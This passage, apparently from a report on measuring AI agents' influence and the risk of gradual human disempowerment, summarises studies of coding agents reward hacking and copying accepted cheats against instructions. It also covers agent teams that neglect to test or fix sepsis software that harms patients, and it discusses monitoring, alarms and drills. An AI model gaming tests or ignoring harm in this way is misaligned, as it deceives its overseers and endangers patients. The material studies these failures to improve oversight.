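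*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

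To find out what drove the copying, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the record's description of it. When the record showed that auditors had later overturned the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. Rejecting a bad submission is therefore not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

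Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round of one experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 not given it. In such a case, whoever wrote the sentence arguably bears much of the responsibility, and an investigator who looked only at the agents would miss this.

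The experiments include an example of overlapping causes. With one OpenAI model, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, 96% when it contained one and 100% when it contained three. Removing two of the three cheats would have reduced cheating by only 4 points, while removing all three would have reduced it by 56. Measuring the effect of removing only one cheat at a time would therefore make each look nearly harmless. Because the cheats played identical roles, the Shapley method would give each a third of the 56 points.

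Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted a cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the planted records are, because most of the cheating neighbours were not assigned at random. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A group's influence also depends on which models are in it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated in any of the tests, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

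Groups can also cause harm because nobody acts. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers. Each built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by one agent. With Claude Opus 4.7, it was 36 points lower.

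Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished system, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it harmed patients. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on safety. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the original difference.

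The 84% figure is less certain than the difference itself. The researchers chose which runs used teams, so they can be confident that teamwork caused the drop in safety. But they did not choose which runs tested the software, and those runs may have differed from the rest in other ways. The AI model that rated the transcripts for these behaviours also had access to each run's result, which could have influenced its ratings, though it had to support them with quotations. When the task was to recommend news articles, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the difference for only one of the five models.

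Changing who is responsible gives better evidence. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to fix any part of the system, raised the sepsis teams' average score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. If a city's nine agents had caused a similar failure, it might be more useful to ask why nobody had made one of them safety lead than to ask which one was at fault.

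### What each design can support

Researchers should match their claims to the design they used. The table shows the strongest conclusion that each can normally support.

| Design | Conclusion | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a past trend | Association | The trend would have changed anyway |
| Comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs | Association | Exposed jobs differ in other ways, or workers move between the groups |
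| Difference-in-differences | Causal estimate for adopters | Adopters were already on a different path, or their agents affect other firms |
| Staggered rollout | Causal estimate until the last group adopts | Departments change their behaviour while waiting |
| Randomized access | Causal estimate for the people, place and period studied | The effect spreads to the comparison group |
| Outage | Causal estimate of suddenly losing agents | People postpone decisions until the service returns |
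| Agent logs | Upper bound on decisions changed directly | Agents influence decisions they take no part in |
| Simulation | A range that depends on its assumptions | The assumptions are wrong |

A bound often requires much less information than an estimate. If agents took part in 300 of the city's 1,000 awards, they can't have directly changed more than 300, even if nobody knows how the officers would have decided without them. The agents could still have affected the other 700 indirectly, by discouraging caterers from bidding.

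Bounds can also make a study useful when agents have affected the comparison group. In the example where adopters cut hiring by 6% and other firms by 2%, agents reduced total hiring by between 0 and 4 points. If researchers could show that the other firms hadn't gained from the agents, including by hiring people the adopters turned away, they could conclude that the reduction was at least 2 points. For a society in which agents affect every firm, a defensible minimum like this may be more useful than a precise figure based on a comparison that isn't credible.

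## Deciding when the measurements warrant an alarm

Even with a good estimate of what agents have changed, a city still has to decide how to respond. Suppose officials override the AI purchasing agents less than they used to, small firms win fewer contracts, and the purchasing office has lost most of its staff. The city could open an inquiry, limit the agents or do nothing. Its evidence will be incomplete, and some of the damage may become harder to undo while it waits for more.

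### An index, a panel or a trigger

A single index gives the public one number to follow and the council one threshold to debate. But averaging can hide a loss in one score, so an alarm set on the index may never go off. Suppose five equally weighted scores all stand at 0.8, and the score for working without agents falls to 0.2. The index drops only to 0.68, so a city with its alarm set at 0.6 would get no warning.

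A panel keeps the indicators separate, so the fall to 0.2 would be obvious. Kulveit and colleagues, whose indicators form a panel, call for early warnings of feedback loops between the economy, culture and politics, but do not specify the critical thresholds. A panel also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Requiring at least three alarms in the same year cuts this to about 8%, but could delay the response to a real problem that shows up in only one indicator.

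Someone also has to bring the readings together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as gathering evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in, and notes that this gets harder when the evidence is hidden, late or scattered across systems. Evidence from a panel of indicators would be scattered if ten different agencies each held some of them.

A fixed trigger commits people in advance to a particular action when a reading crosses a set level. In an experiment the University of Virginia describes, researchers gradually added nutrients to a lake and stopped when its readings crossed preset boundaries. Algae growth quickly declined, while a lake that kept receiving nutrients developed a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

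The trigger worked partly because the researchers could remove the cause at once, which a city that has dismissed its buyers can't do. Triggers can also miss slow changes. A rule that responds to a fall of two percentage points in a year would never respond to an override rate that fell by one point a year from 12% to 2%, so it is better to compare each reading with the level before the agents were introduced. It would be sensible to use a panel for general judgment and fixed triggers for the few readings that show whether people could still take over.

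### More false alarms than true ones

Suppose 5 of 100 institutions are losing human control. A test catches 80% of them, which is 4, but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 95, which is 9.5 on average. Only about 4 of the 13 or 14 alarms are true, even though the test is fairly accurate, because healthy institutions are so much more common.

A second test with the same accuracy changes the result considerably if its errors are independent of the first test's errors.

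| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Cases missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 4 | 9.5 | 1 | 30% |
| Both tests are positive | 3.2 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 77% |
| At least one of two tests is positive | 4.8 | 18 | 0.2 | 21% |

Requiring both tests to be positive removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses almost twice as many real cases as one test alone. The improvement also depends heavily on the two tests making errors independently. Override rates and review times come from the same log, and a year of unusually easy purchases could lower both. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false alarms, only 40% of the remaining alarms would be true. A survey of losing bidders would be a better second test because it uses different data.

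Alarms from the same test become more reliable as the problem spreads. If 50 of the 100 institutions were losing control, the test would produce 40 true alarms and 5 false ones. A monitoring scheme's alarms will therefore be least reliable in its early years, when they would be most useful, and people may learn to ignore them.

An alarm that is right 30% of the time can justify a closer look at an institution, but it is a poor reason to ban the institution's agents. If a closer look costs $50,000, checking every flagged institution costs about $170,000 per real case, which is probably less than the cost of rebuilding a purchasing office. If each alarm instead led to a suspension of the agents costing $1 million, the false alarms alone would cost $9.5 million. The first alarm should therefore lead to a cheap response, and expensive measures should wait for a second source of evidence.

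Nobody yet knows the real error rates of such tests. To measure them, researchers would need a group of institutions that they already knew had lost control, based on some other test, such as making the institutions work without agents.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Repeating a test a year later would remove many chance alarms, but the delay can do harm if the loss is hard to reverse. Suppose an office needs ten experienced buyers to train new ones and is losing four buyers a year. Collecting evidence and agreeing on a budget take two years. If the council starts when ten buyers are left, only two will remain when the money arrives. To still have ten by then, it has to start at eighteen, when the office still looks adequately staffed.

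In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives a more basic reason why people might be unable to reverse a loss of power. If AI systems were in control, they would have to decide to give it back. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds that safeguards such as audits and appeals need the expertise that institutions are losing. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years with them. These dates follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts to plan around, but safeguards plausibly depend on expertise whether or not those assumptions hold.

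Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loss of skill directly:

Change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human skill from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate. The first term represents learning, which requires practice and is faster for people who already have some skill. The second represents forgetting. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn again.

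Park and colleagues call recovery from near zero prohibitively slow, but their equation supports a weaker claim. If people stopped delegating altogether, getting from no skill to 90% would take about three times as long as getting there from 50%. Whether that is prohibitive depends on the learning rate α. In practice, the greater obstacle may be that an institution with no skilled staff would have no one able to do the work if it stopped delegating.

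The model also has a tipping point, when AI reaches about 85% of expert human performance. GPT-4 passed this level in March 2023, according to Park and colleagues' own benchmark averages. Skills could still be declining towards the level the model predicts, but the threshold can no longer provide advance warning. The model's main empirical test is also indirect, because it compares school mathematics scores with internet adoption rather than AI use.

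Monitoring schemes should therefore measure the capacity to reverse delegation itself, and not try to infer it from how capable AI has become.

### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure, depending on how much legitimacy and reversibility each field requires. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat coalition membership as a measurable part of AI risk, alongside security and reliability.

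The wording of such a rule affects how many AI agents it allows. On the city's committee of five, a rule that every decisive coalition must include a human would allow two agents, even though only one of the ten minimal coalitions would then be entirely human. A rule that at least four of the ten must be entirely human would allow only one agent. Both rules would permit five humans to choose from a shortlist written by an agent, so a participation threshold also needs a test for agenda control.

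The second proposal is to benchmark reversibility by assessing whether an organisation could return decisions to humans if it began to lose control faster. Moon and Boudreaux note that the organisation would need to preserve expertise, institutional knowledge and ways for people to deliberate. An organisation can have all of these on paper but not in practice, so the most convincing benchmark is to have it try returning decisions to humans.

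### A week without agents

The city could pick a week at random and have its purchasing office work without agents. The agents would keep running with their output hidden from staff, so the city could compare the two sets of decisions and step in if, say, an ambulance needed parts. Suppose the office normally completes 200 purchases a week, but during the test its three remaining staff complete 70, 10 of them with serious errors, and postpone the other 130. The office has then completed 60 purchases to an acceptable standard, or 30% of its normal work.

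The reasons for the failures may be more useful than that figure. If nobody had a login for the price records, the city could fix that in an afternoon. If nobody knew how to write a specification, the fix could take a year. If suppliers' agents send bids in a format only other agents can read, even a fully staffed office would fail.

A week-long test is too short to cover a large tender that takes six months, and staff who know the date can do urgent work beforehand. It also measures only what the present staff can do, so the city should separately estimate how long it would take to hire and train more, and compare that with the notice period in its vendor contracts. If the vendor can withdraw with three months' notice and rebuilding the office takes eighteen, the city would be without adequate purchasing for more than a year.

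Drills may also preserve some of the skills they test. In Park and colleagues' simulation, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI left them with almost twice as much skill as in the baseline. The real effect could be much smaller, and a drill lasting one week a year would take up only 2% of working time.

There seem to be no published results from a drill like this in a whole office, and the nearest evidence concerns individuals. Park and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, whose detection rate for precancerous growths without AI was 21% lower after 12 weeks of working with it. In another study they cite, students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower on exams without it, but there was no such decline with a version that gave hints instead of answers. If people show weak skills in a drill, changing how they use the agents may therefore help, and removing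 the agents may not be necessary.

### Outages as accidental drills

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at once, as Walker (2026) reported in *Widespread AI outage underway*. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), from the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reports that Google's Gemini went down too, and that Anthropic's problems lasted almost three hours and OpenAI's a little over two. It also remarks that the world, surprisingly, did not stop.

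That is weak evidence that people can manage without AI, because most work can wait three hours. The evidence from outages that people depend on AI is no stronger. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* takes its headline figure from a startup founder's post about a different outage, and he hadn't measured anything. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* treats a ChatGPT outage in December 2024 as a natural experiment, but its data are Reddit discussions, which show how users felt, not how much work they completed. An organisation could learn more by deciding before the next outage what it will count, such as decisions made, decisions postponed and the time taken to clear the backlog.

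The September outage is more informative about backup plans. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers identified no common cause, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or the result of an unnoticed dependency. If two services each fail on one day in 100, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 27 years. A shared dependency could make this far more frequent. A city that relies on a second AI provider as its fallback should test whether people could do the work if both failed.

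### Whether tipping points give advance notice

Some ecologists look for tipping points through critical slowing down, which means that a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it becomes less stable. A simple version is:

Next deviation from normal = a × current deviation + new shock

If a is 0.5, half of a disturbance remains after one period. If a rises to 0.9, nine-tenths remains, and the variance, which is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), becomes about four times as large. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and for a rising correlation between each reading and the next. In the city, the equivalent would be an override rate that used to return to normal within two months of a scandal and now takes ten months.

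These signals have performed poorly in real ecosystems. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review, describes a test on 126 datasets on marine and freshwater species. When variance was the signal, 9% of the results were correct warnings, 53% were false alarms and 38% were missed changes, so only about one warning in seven was right. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested many indicators on plankton from nine lakes and found that most did no better than chance. One version of a machine learning model detected 92% of the coming transitions in monthly data, but it classified only 20% of the stable cases as stable. If 5 of 100 institutions were approaching a transition, those rates would give about 5 true alarms and 76 false ones.

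*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten beehives, five of which collapsed after mite infestations. Its mathematical models of a colony have a tipping point, but in simulations the warning signals, rising variance and correlation, took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant. In the real hives, variance and correlation often rose in healthy colonies too. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, ranking a collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten hives are too few to establish that figure, but the result is a reason to check simple averages before using more elaborate statistics. Hive temperature was also an imperfect indicator, since it sometimes stayed stable while the colony shrank.

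The evidence from finance is slightly more encouraging. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (Guttal et al., 2016) found no critical slowing down before the US stock market crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but variance rose before all four. Over 115 years, the study found 16 periods of strongly rising variability. Nine came before a major or minor crisis, and seven were false alarms. The time between warning and crisis ranged from three months to five years, so the warnings were little help in deciding when to act.

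We have further reasons to doubt that such signals would work for human disempowerment. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, they suit gradual change towards one kind of tipping point and need long series of frequent measurements. AI is changing quickly, and many social statistics are published only quarterly or yearly. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many interacting parts, stable fast-moving variables can mask the one that is losing stability. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals without ever tipping. Agents might even reverse the signal. If they corrected every late delivery within minutes, the city's purchasing would look more stable while its staff lost the ability to run it.

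Human influence may not have a tipping point. Theoretical models can produce one, including an economic model described by MIT in which very accurate agentic AI discourages the individual learning that maintains a community's shared knowledge. But people could also lose influence steadily, with no sudden change to predict, and a city that waited for signs of a tipping point would then never act.

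### People in seats without influence

Once a measure triggers rules, the institutions it covers have a reason to improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value is lost by restricting AI, the stronger the incentive to get around the restriction. A firm that must keep three humans on a committee could hire three people who sign whatever the agent proposes. If the rules also required an override rate of at least 5%, those people could meet it by rejecting minor purchases, such as stationery, while approving every large contract.

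Regulators can sometimes tell from the pattern of results that firms are adjusting their behaviour or their figures to meet a threshold. If the threshold is 5%, and 30 firms report override rates between 5% and 5.5% while only four report rates between 4.5% and 5%, some have probably done so. Regulators can also check a reported number against data the firm doesn't control. Suppose the override rate rises from 2% to 6%, but suppliers' records show that officials changed the winners of contracts above $10,000 as rarely as before. The extra overrides haven't given people more influence over the decisions that matter.

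Firms find it harder to prepare for tests that change. A regulator should repeat a few core measures every year so that people can follow trends, and draw the other tests at random so that no official can favour a friendly firm by choosing them. For example, it could publish a pool of ten tests, including planted errors and short drills, and draw three each year after the period they cover has ended. If a firm's core measures improve for several years while its results on the random tests don't, the regulator should investigate, even if the firm has never crossed a trigger.
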